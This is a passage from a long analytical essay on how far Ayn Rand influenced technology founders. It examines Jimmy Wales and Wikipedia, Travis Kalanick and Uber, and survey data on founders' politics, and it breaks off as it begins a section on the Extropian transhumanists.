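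Sanger was not an Objectivist. In Vice's *Wikipedia's Co-Founder Is Wikipedia's Biggest Critic*, he describes himself as a gadfly who found flaws in other members' confident pronouncements and annoyed many of them, including Wales. Around 1995, Wales phoned him unexpectedly to continue the argument. Sanger also set up his own list, the Association for Systematic Philosophy, where most members were libertarians who liked Rand or at least didn't hate her. In Econlib's *Jimbo and Me* (2007), an economist recalls a "protracted debate" there with Wales over Rand's meta-ethics, her account of what moral claims rest on and the most contested part of her system.

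In January 2000 Sanger sent his online friends an idea for a news blog. Wales instead offered him a job editing a free encyclopedia called Nupedia for Bomis, Wales's web company. Nupedia put each article through seven stages of expert review. Wales says he realized it would fail when he sat down to write an entry on the option-pricing theorist Robert Merton and felt that he was back in graduate school, waiting for professors to grade him. Only 24 articles had completed review by the time Nupedia closed in 2003.

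The solution came from the programmer Ben Kovitz, another acquaintance from the mailing lists. Over dinner on 2 January 2001, he told Sanger about wikis, websites that any visitor can edit. Sanger emailed Wales that night to ask for the software, and Wikipedia opened the same month. It had 20,000 articles by the end of the year.

Wales and Sanger have argued ever since about who founded Wikipedia. Smallbones (2026), in *Is Larry Sanger the co-founder of Wikipedia?*, argues that Sanger was an employee under Wales's direct supervision throughout. In a 2005 memoir on Slashdot, Sanger credited Wales with funding and guiding the project but objected to press reports that made Wikipedia sound like Wales's idea alone. Whichever account is right, Wales found Sanger through an Objectivist mailing list, and Sanger heard about wikis from a friend he had made in the same circle. Rand's readers mattered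 here mainly as a social network, and a mailing list on another subject might have served as well.

### What Wales has said about Rand

When C-SPAN asked Wales in 2005 whether he was a follower of Rand, he said yes and singled out the virtue of independence. His example was Roark, who takes a job in a quarry when he can't get work without compromising his designs. Wales said that what he was doing, and how he did it, mattered more to him than any amount of money, "because it's my artistic work". He described his politics as individual rights and dealing with people by reason, without initiating force. He also thought Rand was right to refuse the label "libertarian", and called the Libertarian Party "lunatics".

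Wales acknowledged in January 2007 that he was an Objectivist, according to destinyland's summary in *Jimmy Wales's Open Source Collaboration Tips*. The Signpost's *In the news* (2008) summarises an essay he wrote the following year on what Wikipedia had changed, in which he argued that people can collaborate objectively if they accept the non-initiation of force as a fundamental principle. Chozick (2013) reports in *Jimmy Wales Is Not an Internet Billionaire* that Wales's daughter Kira is named after the heroine of *We the Living*.

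By October 2020 Wales sounded more detached. In *Jimmy Wales on Systems and Incentives (Ep. 109)*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him to rate Rand's theory of knowledge. Wales called it underrated and praised her insights into how people form concepts. Asked for the weakest part of her philosophy, he said that her writing lacked kindness. He said that at 21 he might have wanted to "crush the state", but he now considered himself a gradualist who would hesitate to abolish zoning laws overnight. When Cowen asked about transhumanism, Wales said that its enthusiasts probably overrated it and everyone else underrated it. He did not connect it with Rand.

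In Chicago Booth's *You Can't Buy Trust* (2026), Wales still said that he believed in reality and that true statements are "recognized facts of reality". Rand's system starts from the same position, although many philosophers who reject the rest of her system would accept that starting point. Wales seems to have kept her view of reality and knowledge longer than her politics.

### Unpaid work and rational self-interest

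Critics have long thought Wales's philosophy an odd fit with his encyclopedia. The Wikipedian's *What Does Objectivism Have to Do With Wikipedia?* takes up the question, which the writer Evgeny Morozov raised in a review of a history of the site. In *Atlas Shrugged*, Galt swears that he "will never live for the sake of another man" or expect anyone else to live for him. Thousands of people writing free articles for strangers can seem to break that oath. The investor Brad Feld, who doesn't consider himself an Objectivist, loves Galt's line so much that his mother made a painting of it, as Feld (2009) writes in *Mike Wallace Interviews Ayn Rand About Objectivism*.

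Much of the contradiction disappears under Rand's definitions of altruism and sacrifice, because she condemned a duty to live for others, not projects that people choose and value. Wales describes volunteers who enjoy arguing with other clever people, including a subculture that documents the history of trains. A train enthusiast who would rather spend an evening writing about locomotives than working paid overtime is not making a sacrifice. Wales was living on what he had earned as a trader, and told C-SPAN that he couldn't think of anything "cooler to be doing".

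This defence goes too far if it treats every free choice as self-interested, because Rand thought people constantly sacrificed themselves voluntarily. Her test is whether a value serves the life of the person who holds it. She would approve of a volunteer who writes about trains for pleasure, but not of one who makes thousands of edits a month out of guilt towards readers and loses a job over it. Wikipedia can therefore be compatible with Objectivism even if some of its editors have motives Rand would reject.

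Wales thought at first that Wikipedia could make a profit, and he gives two explanations for changing his mind. The practical one is that a couple of dozen volunteers with full access to the servers kept the site running, and they would not have given their time to what he called the "Make Jimbo Rich Fund". Without them he would have needed advertising to pay for staff. An Objectivist should have no trouble with this, since the volunteers set their terms and Wales accepted them. He also co-founded another company, later called Wikia, that hosted wikis on subjects such as Star Wars and sold advertising.

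His other explanation is harder to reconcile with Rand's views. Wales said he was driven by the thought that ignorance causes war, terrorism and poverty, and he spoke of the "charitable mission" of giving everyone on the planet an encyclopedia. Rand did not object to charity but denied that it was a major virtue, whereas Wales made it the purpose of his best-known work.

The trader principle also fits Wikipedia badly. Volunteers may get company and a reputation in return for their work, but most readers give nothing back. Wales told Chicago Booth that Wikipedia was a gift to the world and that, like a family's Christmas dinner, it was "non-capitalist" but not anti-capitalist. He dismissed the idea that his mother pays for her dinner by saying nice things to the children. Rand would not have put it so crudely, but she did extend the trader principle to love. Wales now places loving relationships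 outside exchange altogether, which takes him further from her than running a non-profit does.

### Collective authorship and the neutrality rule

Wales comes close to agreeing with Roark, who tells his jury that no work is ever done collectively by a majority decision. In 2007 he told an interviewer that he was "very skeptical" of applying the "wisdom of crowds" to Wikipedia, though outsiders often explain the site that way. Reason's *Wikipedia Versus Wisdom of Crowds* quotes him as accepting that many people with different information can outdo a small team if they share what they know. He rejected the belief in a "mystical collective intelligence" and the idea that averaging many opinions will produce the right answer.

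Wales preferred a comparison with the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror in a murder trial doubts the evidence and persuades the other eleven, one by one, to acquit. He said the best Wikipedia debates go the same way when the lone dissenter is reasonable and answers each criticism. Editors give such a person a chance by trying to settle disputes by weighing arguments rather than voting. They avoid votes partly because either side could recruit supporters from elsewhere on the internet. According to Reason's *Wikipedia and Beyond*, Wales also says that most entries have two or three authors.

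The comparison makes Wikipedia look more like Rand's world than it is. The juror succeeds only because he persuades the others, and an editor who is right but unpersuasive will lose. Even an editor who wins doesn't keep control of the text, because Wikipedia's contributors agree in advance that anyone may alter their work. Roark blew up Cortlandt because other people had altered his design. Rand would have no political objection to Wikipedia, since the contributors' consent means that nobody's rights are violated. But it is a strange arrangement for an admirer of Roark, whose integrity consists largely in refusing to let a committee change his work.

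Wales may have kept the role of Roark for himself, since the "artistic work" he spoke of was the project as a whole. He set some core rules, including neutrality, and in 2005 he was still the final authority on disputes. But unlike Roark, who never planned to hand over his buildings, Wales compared his position to that of the British monarchy and said his power should shrink until it was mostly symbolic.

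The neutrality rule forbids Wikipedia to take sides on controversial questions, so an editor who is sure one side is wrong must still describe its case fairly. Wales has a reasonable answer to the objection that this retreats from Rand's view that reality is, in the words of the Catholic magazine Commonweal, "fixed and objectively knowable". He thinks there is a truth about, say, the effect of minimum wages on employment, and that people who disagree about it can still agree on an accurate account of the debate. Neutrality also does not require an article to present the idea that the moon is made of cheese as one side of a debate. An entry on Objectivism from the site's first weeks, which Reagle has reconstructed in *Wikipedia 10K Redux*, shows how well this can work. It sets out Rand's tenets one by one, as a reader of any persuasion might want.

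A related rule, the ban on original research, is harder to reconcile with Rand's ideas. Wales says it began as a way to turn away "physics crackpots" politely, because volunteers can't judge a new theory of magnetism and should wait until a proper journal has published it. The policy is sensible, but it would also have excluded Equality's electric light in *Anthem*, which no recognised authority had approved, although Wikipedia would have treated him far more kindly than the scholars did.

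Jennifer Burns discusses Wikipedia near the end of her 2009 biography of Rand, in a passage that *Wales and Objectivism* reproduces. She finds it ironic that Rand became popular with entrepreneurs who were "pioneering new forms of community", and sees "warring sensibilities" in Wikipedia. In her view, its emphasis on individual empowerment and its risky model reflect Rand, while its trust in crowds and cooperation contradicts Rand's adage that "all creation is individual".

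Burns is right about the tension but partly wrong about its source. Wales had publicly rejected the wisdom of crowds two years earlier, and he told C-SPAN that a core of committed editors did by far the most work. Founding a community is also compatible with Rand's ideas, since Galt's Gulch is one, and people join Wikipedia as freely as the strikers joined the valley. The better reason to call Wales's admiration for Rand ironic is that Wikipedians give their work to everyone, while the strikers lived by trade and kept their inventions from the outside world until it changed.

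### Hayek and free software

Wales has credited Wikipedia's organisation much more directly to Friedrich Hayek than to Rand. He points to "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), in which Hayek argued that because knowledge is scattered, the people who have it should make the decisions. Wales's example is a restaurant owner who knows how much bread to order for tomorrow. On the blog of the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, he wrote that "one can't understand my ideas about Wikipedia without understanding Hayek". He repeated the point in a lecture that the Cato Institute describes in *Inaugural Joseph K. McLaughlin Lecture*.

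It is less certain how early Hayek influenced Wales. Shah's *Origins of Wikipedia* repeats the story that Wikipedia began in an economics class at Auburn, where Mark Thornton taught Wales Hayek's essay. Organizations and Markets' *Hayek and Wikipedia* (2007) accepts the influence but finds the story of the impressed undergraduate a little too good to be true, because the essay is so hard that the piece's author, an academic, had stopped assigning it.

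Nupedia, Wales's first encyclopedia, is a stronger reason to doubt that Hayek's essay gave him his design, because it sent every article to a central panel of experts. Sanger worked out most of Nupedia's organisation, but he says Wales wanted rigorous vetting from the start. Wales took up the wiki only after that system had failed, when Bomis was short of money and the new software was free and easy to install. Hayek may have helped him see why the wiki worked and resist putting an editor in charge of it.

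The analogy also has limits. *Wikipedia, Hayek and the marketplace* (2012) explains that Hayek distinguished the scientific knowledge found in books from knowledge of particular times and places, and his argument against planning depends on the second kind. An encyclopedia that accepts only published facts contains mostly the first kind, and it has no prices. Wales told Chicago Booth in 2026 that the comparison was "only an analogy", and he ridiculed proposals to make editors stake money on their changes as selling the truth to the highest bidder.

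Wales told C-SPAN that he got the idea for Wikipedia from watching the growth of free software, which volunteers write together and anyone may copy or change. He has also said that Eric Raymond's essay "The Cathedral and the Bazaar" opened his eyes to mass collaboration. This explanation fits the sequence of events best, because both Nupedia and Wikipedia were free for anyone to reuse, but only Wikipedia was decentralised.

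### How far Rand's influence went

Unlike the founders who merely admire Rand, Wales held her doctrines, at least from the 1990s until about 2008. He studied her epistemology, argued about her ethics and described his politics in her terms.

The evidence that he acted on those doctrines is much weaker. The strongest evidence is that he gave up a possible fortune from advertising and used Roark to explain why he didn't mind. But he gave that explanation four years after Wikipedia began, and in the same interview he attributed the choice of a non-profit to the volunteers' wishes and the charitable mission. His essay linking Wikipedia to the non-initiation of force came later still. He names Hayek and the free software movement as his sources for Wikipedia's design, and a founder who had never read *The Fountainhead* could have learned the same lessons from them.

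## How many founders follow Rand: testimony and surveys

Jimmy Wales is only one founder, and he read Rand more thoroughly than most. In 2016 the journalist Nick Bilton wrote in Vanity Fair that Rand was perhaps the most influential figure in the technology industry. If he was right, founders should be unusually likely to have read her, or at least to share her views. Journalists have mostly supported the claim with a few famous names. Researchers have surveyed founders about their politics, but not about Rand.

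### How the claim spread

Christopher Hitchens wrote about Rand's popularity with technology executives as early as 2001. The British film-maker Adam Curtis brought the idea to a much larger audience in 2011 with his BBC series *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace*. The first episode connected Rand with the Californian entrepreneurs of the 1990s and with Alan Greenspan, a member of her circle who later ran the US Federal Reserve. By April 2015 the idea seemed to be taken for granted. Kosoff (2015) wrote in *How the CEO of the most valuable private tech company* that Rand had inspired "a lot of leaders in Silicon Valley" and named Uber's Travis Kalanick as one of the most prominent examples.

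Bilton's article followed in 2016. In April 2017 Jonathan Freedland wrote a Guardian essay on Rand's following in both Silicon Valley and Donald Trump's Washington. That summer the New York Times columnist James B. Stewart dropped Bilton's "perhaps", writing that Vanity Fair had "anointed" Rand the industry's most influential figure, ahead of Steve Jobs. His column also appeared in Gulf News as *Keep Ayn Rand out of business models*.

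The story about Jobs also became more certain as it was retold. When Jobs resigned from Apple in 2011, his co-founder Steve Wozniak told Bloomberg that the young Jobs had read a lot of books, and added, "I think Atlas Shrugged might have been one of them back then." Metro Silicon Valley's *Ayn Rand and Silicon Valley* quotes this remark right after stating that Jobs, Peter Thiel and Kalanick "have all paid homage to Rand". Wozniak was guessing about what a friend had read decades earlier, and he did not say that Jobs admired the book.

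### What founders say about themselves

The best testimony comes from founders who describe their own beliefs. John McCaskey, a software entrepreneur who appears in Curtis's film, was a committed Objectivist. He sat on the board of the Ayn Rand Institute until 2010, when he resigned in a dispute with Peikoff over a new theory of induction that Peikoff had endorsed.

Jason Crawford (2012), another first-hand witness, calls himself an Objectivist in *Ayn Rand and Silicon Valley* and says the same of several "less prominent investors and entrepreneurs". He distinguishes this group from the venture capitalists Fred Wilson, who recommends *Atlas Shrugged*, and Brad Feld, who is "a fan".

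Mark Cuban, who became a billionaire by selling the internet broadcaster Broadcast.com, has also described Rand's effect on him, but he reports a weaker influence. He has said that *The Fountainhead* encouraged him to think as an individual and take risks. A reader can learn that from the novel's hero, Howard Roark, without holding any view on laissez-faire.

The evidence for Jobs is weaker, because it rests on another man's hesitant memory. The evidence for Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, is weaker still. Writers sometimes include him among Rand's admirers without quoting him, and a reputation for ruthlessness in business doesn't show that he admires her. Donations are also uncertain evidence. Metro Silicon Valley mentions a donation to the Ayn Rand Institute from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but such foundations pass on money for many donors, so it could have come from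 a single admirer.

### Travis Kalanick's changing account

Kalanick, who co-founded Uber and ran it until 2017, has said more about Rand than most founders, and he has contradicted himself. Someone on the question-and-answer site Mahalo asked how Rand would react to current conditions in the United States. Kalanick replied that he had recently finished *Atlas Shrugged* and had been struck by a statistic that 141,000 people paid half of California's taxes. If they went "on strike", he wrote, the state "would be done for". *Travis Shrugged* (Carr, 2012) quotes the answer as proof that Kalanick followed Rand.

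It proves that he had read the novel and liked its central idea, but he changed that idea. Rand's strikers matter because nobody else can invent or run what they do. A strike of the biggest taxpayers would also include heirs and the well-connected business people she despised.

By 2012 Kalanick was using the cover of a Rand novel as his Twitter picture. When the Washington Post asked him about it, he laughed, said that *The Fountainhead* was one of his favourite books, and called the picture "less of a political statement", adding that he was "a fan of architecture". In another remark, quoted by the book recommendation website Read This Twice, he more frankly acknowledged "an uncanny resemblance", especially to *Atlas Shrugged*.

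The New Republic's *Über Mensch* identifies the picture as the cover of *Atlas Shrugged* instead, and reports Kalanick's explanation from January 2013. He said he refused to remove it precisely because he had been told to. He called the book "a great story of somebody who stood up for what they believe in". He avoided political labels, wasn't registered to vote in California, and had moved on to books about America's founding fathers.

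In 2015 he denied having any particular affinity for Rand's books. "I didn't even know what a libertarian was," he told Fast Company SA (2015), whose interviewer thought he was overcorrecting. Fortune (2015) reported that he had once named *The Fountainhead* as his favourite book. Each position suited him at the time, because a rebel leader was useful to an embattled start-up but not to a large company with bad press. His friends told Fast Company SA that his only ideology was contrarianism, which fits his reason for keeping the picture.

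His description of his own politics also differs from Rand's views. In Business Insider India's *19 quotes that illustrate the unrelenting genius of controversial multibillionaire Uber CEO*, he calls himself a "trustbuster" and "pro-efficiency", and says he wants as much economic activity as possible at the lowest possible price because that is "good for everybody". Rand opposed antitrust law, and she defended trade as the right of the people trading, whether or not everyone else gained. However, the "trust" Kalanick wanted to break was a taxi trade that depended on government licences, which Rand would also have wanted to abolish.

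### Whether Uber's fights need Rand to explain them

Uber usually entered a city the same way. It checked with lawyers that its service was arguably legal, hired staff, recruited drivers and opened for business. When officials objected, it asked its customers to flood them with emails and tweets. Kalanick called this a "playbook" that companies in other industries would follow. In a Wall Street Journal interview that Econlib (2013) quotes, he said Uber had ignored a cease-and-desist order. He regarded such an order as only an opinion that Uber should stop. Uber disagreed with that opinion, and nobody had taken the company to court.

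Kalanick justified these tactics with an argument close to Rand's. Techdirt's *Uber's CEO* reports that he believed taxi rules existed to protect established companies. He also accused regulators of making "backroom deals" with the taxi trade for decades, according to Next City's *How Uber Got Us to Care About Taxicab Regulations*. Rand's admirers made a similar argument. The Atlas Society's *Was UberTAXI Unwelcome in New York?* (2012) attacked the "cronyist" thinking behind New York's medallions, taxi licences that the city issues in artificially limited numbers.

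Taxi economics can explain the conflict without Rand. A cap on licences makes each one valuable, so the owners have good reason to resist newcomers. Anyone who wants to sell rides through a phone app must fight the rules or find a way round them. Uber's rivals did the same. Lyft and SideCar, whose drivers used their own cars, told regulators that they only licensed a technology platform, and they called the fare a "suggested donation". SideCar also sued the city of Austin for the right to operate, though nobody has attributed its conduct to *The Fountainhead*.

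The order of events also counts against a large role for Rand. Kalanick's first company, the file-sharing service Scour, began its fight with Hollywood in 1998, and the studios sued it for a quarter of a trillion dollars. He told the Wall Street Journal that the taxi regulators' threats felt "like homecoming". Yet he told The New Republic in 2013 that he had read *Atlas Shrugged* only a couple of years before. He may have read *The Fountainhead* earlier, but he had plainly learned to enjoy this kind of fight before he finished *Atlas Shrugged*, the novel he compared it to.

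Kalanick did not always behave like one of Rand's heroes, either. In April 2013 he published a paper complaining that Lyft and SideCar had gained an advantage because cities had given no "clear guidance or enforcement" on ride-sharing. The New Republic said he now sounded like the taxi companies, but credited him for deciding to compete with the newcomers. Carr adds that while Kalanick was condemning backroom deals in Washington, the Washington Post found documents showing that Uber had sought private arrangements there itself. Asking officials to lift a barrier for everyone would be consistent with Rand's principles, but seeking a private exemption would look more like her "aristocracy of pull".

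Carr's own case against Rand has weaknesses. He describes how Uber gave New York cab drivers free iPhones and promised to "take care of" any legal trouble. By his account, Uber then called the drivers in for their pay and a bonus, but asked for the phones back because the taxi service was closing. Carr calls this "classic Rand". But if Uber misled the drivers about why it wanted to see them, it broke Rand's rule against gaining anything by deceit.

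He also quotes two sentences from Rand that he thinks any "disruptive" founder might have said. The first, about who is going to stop the speaker, is a loose version of Roark's reply to the dean of his architecture school. The second is the villain Floyd Ferris's threat to pass so many laws that everyone becomes a criminal. Rodgers had quoted it as a warning, but Carr treats it as an excuse for breaking the law.

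Rand probably gave Kalanick a flattering way to describe a fight that Uber would have had anyway. That may have made him a little more determined, though his friends say he was already very determined.

### Jason Crawford's defence

Crawford published his essay on 25 October 2012, the day after Carr's attack, while people in the industry were arguing about Kalanick and Rand. He argues that Objectivism appeals to founders because it matches the best customs of their trade. He compares the Valley's ideal of the "maker" to Roark and to Hank Rearden, who works for ten years on his new metal. He also points out that investors value independent judgement, because an investment pays best when the investor is right and most other people are wrong.

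In his argument about long-range thinking, Crawford says that Silicon Valley looks down on people who cheat their co-founders, employees or investors. Founders and investors meet repeatedly, so their reputations have to last a lifetime. Rand likewise thought that people need moral principles because nobody can work out the distant consequences of each act separately. On this view, a founder who lies to close a deal acts against their own interests, so Rand's defence of selfishness does not permit everything that is profitable.

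Crawford also links Rand to the Silicon Valley maxim that a company should create more value than it captures. He calls this a corollary of the trader principle, since anyone who captures more than they create is seeking the unearned. He is only partly right. The two founders with the dental software charge $100 a month, which captures $60 of the value they create and leaves the clinic $200. At $290 they would capture $250 and leave the clinic $10. Rand would accept either price if the clinic did, and in both cases the founders create more than they capture. The maxim goes beyond her principle if it means they should choose the lower price out of generosity, and otherwise it adds nothing to an ordinary honest sale.

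Crawford shows that an Objectivist can fit in well in Silicon Valley, but not that the Valley got its customs from Rand. For example, he quotes the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on the value of trust without suggesting that Hoffman learned it from her. People in a small industry who keep doing business with each other could develop these habits without her influence.

Kalanick's departure from Uber in 2017 prompted another defence of Rand. In his New York Times column, Stewart noted that several business people with a reputation for following Rand had run into trouble, including Edward Lampert, whose management had brought Sears and Kmart close to bankruptcy. The Ayn Rand Institute's *New York Times Quotes Yaron Brook on Businessmen Inspired by Ayn Rand* summarises the reply of Brook, the institute's executive chairman, who distinguished the many business people inspired by Rand from the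 few who have studied her philosophy. A handful of failures is weak evidence against Rand in any case, since Stewart did not count the admirers who succeeded. But Brook's distinction clears Rand of blame by excluding most of her admirers, so it also weakens any claim that she has a large following.

### How many readers chance would produce

So many Americans have read *Atlas Shrugged* that any large group of them will include some readers. In October 2007 the polling firm Zogby asked 1,239 American adults whether they had read it, and 8.1 per cent said yes. Ayn Rand Contra Human Nature (2009), a blog critical of Objectivism, reproduces the result. At that rate, a random sample of 600 adults would contain about 49 readers, or roughly 32 to 65 given the poll's margin of error of 2.8 percentage points.

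If 49 of 600 founders had read Rand, a reporter could fill a long article with their names, even though founders would be no keener on her than anyone else. Far fewer than 49 names recur in the press.

The comparison figure of 49 may be too low. KFFB's *“Atlas Shrugged” Survey Delivers Surprising Results* (2009) reports a 2009 online Zogby survey in which 24.8 per cent of 2,232 respondents had read the novel. At that rate, a sample of 600 would include about 149 readers. The novel sold unusually well after the financial crisis, but a real increase on this scale is hard to believe. It would require some 38 million new readers in two years among about 225 million American adults, and all of Rand's books together have sold a little over 30 million copies. More likely, the people who answered the online survey were keener readers, or more interested in politics, than the public as a whole.

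Founders are also better educated than the average adult, so they probably read more novels of every kind. A fair test would ask founders and similar people in other professions the same question, then ask those who had read the book what they thought of it. The second question matters because a YouGov survey found that 61 per cent of Americans had heard of Rand but fewer agreed with her.

### What technology entrepreneurs believe

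Without such a test, the best evidence is a survey of founders' politics. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) drew a random sample of founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a technology industry database. They contacted 4,245 people in February 2017, and 691 (16 per cent) replied. They excluded 88 who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States, leaving 603. Most were millionaires, and the median respondent's company had raised well over $1 million in venture capital. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 1,152 donors to the two main parties and 1,636 members of the public. The American Journal of Political Science published the results in 2019.

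One question, which comes close to a test of Rand's politics, was whether people would like to live in a society where government provides only national defence and police protection, so that they "could be left alone to earn whatever they could". This is Rand's view of the state, except that she would have added law courts. In another question, people chose between four combinations of policy, which differed in whether government should regulate business tightly and whether it should tax the wealthy to pay for social programmes. Rand would have rejected both the regulation and the taxes.

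| Share of each group | Technology entrepreneurs | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats (public) | Republicans (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want only defence and police | 23.5% | 5.1% | 68.4% | 43.8% | 62.5% |
| No tight regulation, but tax the wealthy for social programmes | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 36.3% | 34.5% |
| Neither tight regulation nor such taxes | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 3.9% | 27.4% |

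Ordinary Democrats were nearly twice as likely as founders to want a government limited to defence and police. This probably reflects the question's wording more than their convictions, since many people will agree that they would like to be left alone. Fewer than 4 per cent of the same Democrats chose the combination with neither tight regulation nor taxes for social programmes. The founders answered the two questions more consistently. About a fifth of them seem to share the broad outline of Rand's politics, a smaller share than among Republican voters and far smaller than among Republican donors. Even that fifth will include people who took their views from Friedman, their parents or a dislike of paying tax, so Objectivists can only be part of it.

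Most of the others held views far from Rand's. Of the founders, 82 per cent supported universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and 83 per cent wanted to raise taxes on incomes above $1 million. Three-quarters had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 8.8 per cent had supported Trump. In Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, the researchers said that over 75 per cent of founders had rejected libertarian ideology.

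Founders do agree with Rand about much regulation. Among the founders, 82 per cent thought it was too hard to fire workers, 74 per cent wanted labour unions to have less influence, and 70 per cent opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis. Malhotra told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that founders want to let markets work and then redistribute the income. Rand would have thought this combination contradictory, though an economist may find it sensible. She would have said that if the two software founders earned their $60 by honest trade, nobody else's need gives the state a claim on it.

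Self-interest could explain the founders' dislike of regulation, so Broockman and colleagues also asked about florists, a trade in which few founders can have had a stake. They asked half of each group whether Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high, was fair, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93 per cent accepted surge pricing and 96 per cent accepted the florists' increase. Most members of the public, in both parties, thought the florists' increase was unfair. The researchers also found that computer science students at Stanford were more sceptical of regulation than biology students there, which suggests that people bring some of this attitude with them into the industry.

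Founders seem to believe in markets as well as profit from them. That belief may come from Rand, but it could also come from a first-year economics course, which teaches why flowers cost more on Valentine's Day. The founders' support for taxes and public healthcare is easier to understand if they learned about markets from economics rather than from Rand.

The survey under-represented companies that had closed, and its typical respondent ran a firm of around 100 people and was not a public figure, so the most powerful founders may think differently. Some well-known founders, including Elon Musk, have since allied themselves with Trump, and a new survey might find fewer Democrats. But opinion would have to shift a great deal for a group in which four-fifths wanted universal healthcare to agree with Rand.

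### The richest hundred

Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021), in *A class for itself?*, studied the people Broockman's survey was least likely to reach. They started from the Forbes list of the 100 richest people in technology in 2017, who had an average age of 54 and included only six women. According to Research Career, the team asked all 100 for an interview and only one agreed. The researchers instead collected 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had verified accounts in English, and the same number from a random sample of American Twitter users. They then used a computer to count certain kinds of words.

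The rich technologists used words connected with merit in 4,633 tweets, against 2,267 for the general sample. They also used about twice as many words about achievement. Torpey told Inverse that a belief in meritocracy was among the strongest features of their worldview. This belief resembles Rand's view that people should get what they earn. But the researchers' list of merit words includes "value" and every word beginning with "great", and "great" was one of the two words the rich technologists used most. The method therefore counts a chief executive's tweet advertising a great new product as a remark about merit. The researchers also acknowledge that public relations staff may have written some of the tweets.

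Their other material suggests that Rand had less influence. Brockmann and colleagues read the letters of 17 technology billionaires who had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give at least half of one's wealth to charity, and the mission statements of 60 of the group's foundations. The writers often promised to make the world a better place, though no more often than other very rich people did. Rand would not have recommended charity to justify a fortune. Some of the writers may only have been following the conventions of philanthropy, but a sincere follower of Rand would have had no reason to do so.

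A newer study from the Hebrew University covers employees. European Friends of the Hebrew University's *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future?* reports that technology workers are liberal but not uniform, and that those who don't write software often have more in common with other professional elites than with developers. This is a reason not to treat the industry as a single group when judging any author's influence on it.

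### Lisa Duggan and Adrian Daub

Opinion surveys may miss Rand's main influence. The historian Lisa Duggan of New York University, who wrote *Mean Girl: Ayn Rand and the Culture of Greed*, thinks Rand mainly taught her readers how to feel. In Rand's fiction, superior people are beautiful and exciting and everyone else is in their way. Literary Hub's *How Ayn Rand Became the Spirit of Our Time* compares this to the high-school hierarchy in the film *Mean Girls*. Jacobin's *Ayn Rand Had a Fragile Ego, Incoherent Ideas, and Bad Taste* (2024), which introduces an interview with Duggan, also says Rand has shaped the "mood" of the present even more than its politics and economics.

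Duggan told Metro Silicon Valley that the Valley is "chock full of Rand fans" who base their self-image partly on Roark or Galt, the genius who should be free of regulators, organised workers and social inferiors. She does not say how many of these fans there are, but the survey by Broockman and colleagues gives her some support. When they asked whether entrepreneurs get too much credit compared with ordinary people who work hard, founders resisted the idea about as strongly as Republican donors did.

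The same survey also contains evidence against Duggan's theory. Founders scored very low on racial resentment, and 59 per cent wanted the government to spend more on the poor, which would be surprising if they had learned to despise unsuccessful people. The theory is hard to test, though, because someone can vote for higher taxes and still feel superior to the people who receive the money. Even a founder who does feel superior might have learned it from being rich. Duggan concedes that many readers like Rand for praising creativity over conformity, which is much closer to what Cuban and Kalanick say they found in the novels.

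Adrian Daub, a literary scholar at Stanford, devotes a chapter on genius to Rand in his book *What Tech Calls Thinking* (2020). He argues that the technology industry picks up fragments of older ideas without the arguments behind them and uses them to make its business sound new and inevitable. His argument fits the evidence about founders better than Bilton's claim does. Kalanick used the strike in *Atlas Shrugged* to make a point about California's tax revenue, and Cuban kept Roark's self-reliance.

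Daub also doubts that companies such as Uber have invented much. He argues that hailing a cab has changed little, and that Uber got rid of steady jobs, unions and other people's share of the profits. He exaggerates the loss in New York, where many taxi drivers already leased their cabs and worked for themselves. His argument is stronger against the comparison with Rand's heroes, since Rearden invents a new metal and Uber sends out ordinary cars. An Objectivist could answer that Dagny Taggart is also one of Rand's heroes and only runs trains, and that Uber's passengers chose the service when they could still hail a taxi.

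## The Extropians, 1988 to 2006

The Extropians left more direct evidence of Rand's influence than the founders in those surveys, who were not asked about her. This small group of futurists, centred in California, started the first organised transhumanist movement in 1988, and many of their manifestos, reading lists and email arguments survive. Their leader, Max More, knew Rand's work well. He recommended *Atlas Shrugged* for years, while arguing that her theory of knowledge had helped turn her followers into dogmatists.

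### The magazine, the email list and the institute

More grew up in Britain as Max O'Connor. While studying philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s, he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, according to The Observer (1995). Alcor is an American organisation that freezes people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California, where he met another graduate student, Tom Bell.

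Both men took new names. O'Connor chose "More" to remind himself always to improve, and Bell wrote as Tom Morrow. Murnane sees the same habit among Objectivists, since Rand had also changed her name and Nathaniel Branden was born Nathan Blumenthal. This is only a resemblance. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who used the word "transhuman" before More did, had also renamed himself FM-2030.

Morrow coined the word "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the physicists' term for disorder. He and More meant it as a metaphor for growth in intelligence, order and vitality. In late summer 1988 they published 50 copies of the first issue of a magazine, *Extropy*, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000). Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew some of the group, describes a mixture of life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and "uploading" (moving a mind into a computer). The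 magazine had several thousand subscribers by the time it moved to the web in 1997.

An email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. The sociologist James Hughes, a transhumanist and a critic of the group, writes in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) that thousands of people subscribed to the lists, but most of those who called themselves Extropians had never met another one. Small groups did meet in California, Boston and Washington.

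The institute held its first conference in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the main speech, on how robots would inevitably supersede humans, and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler also spoke. The institute held four more conferences by 2001. Goertzel also counts the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly of Wired among the well-known people behind the movement. In 2006 the institute's board closed it, saying its mission was "essentially completed".

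### What the Extropians took from Rand

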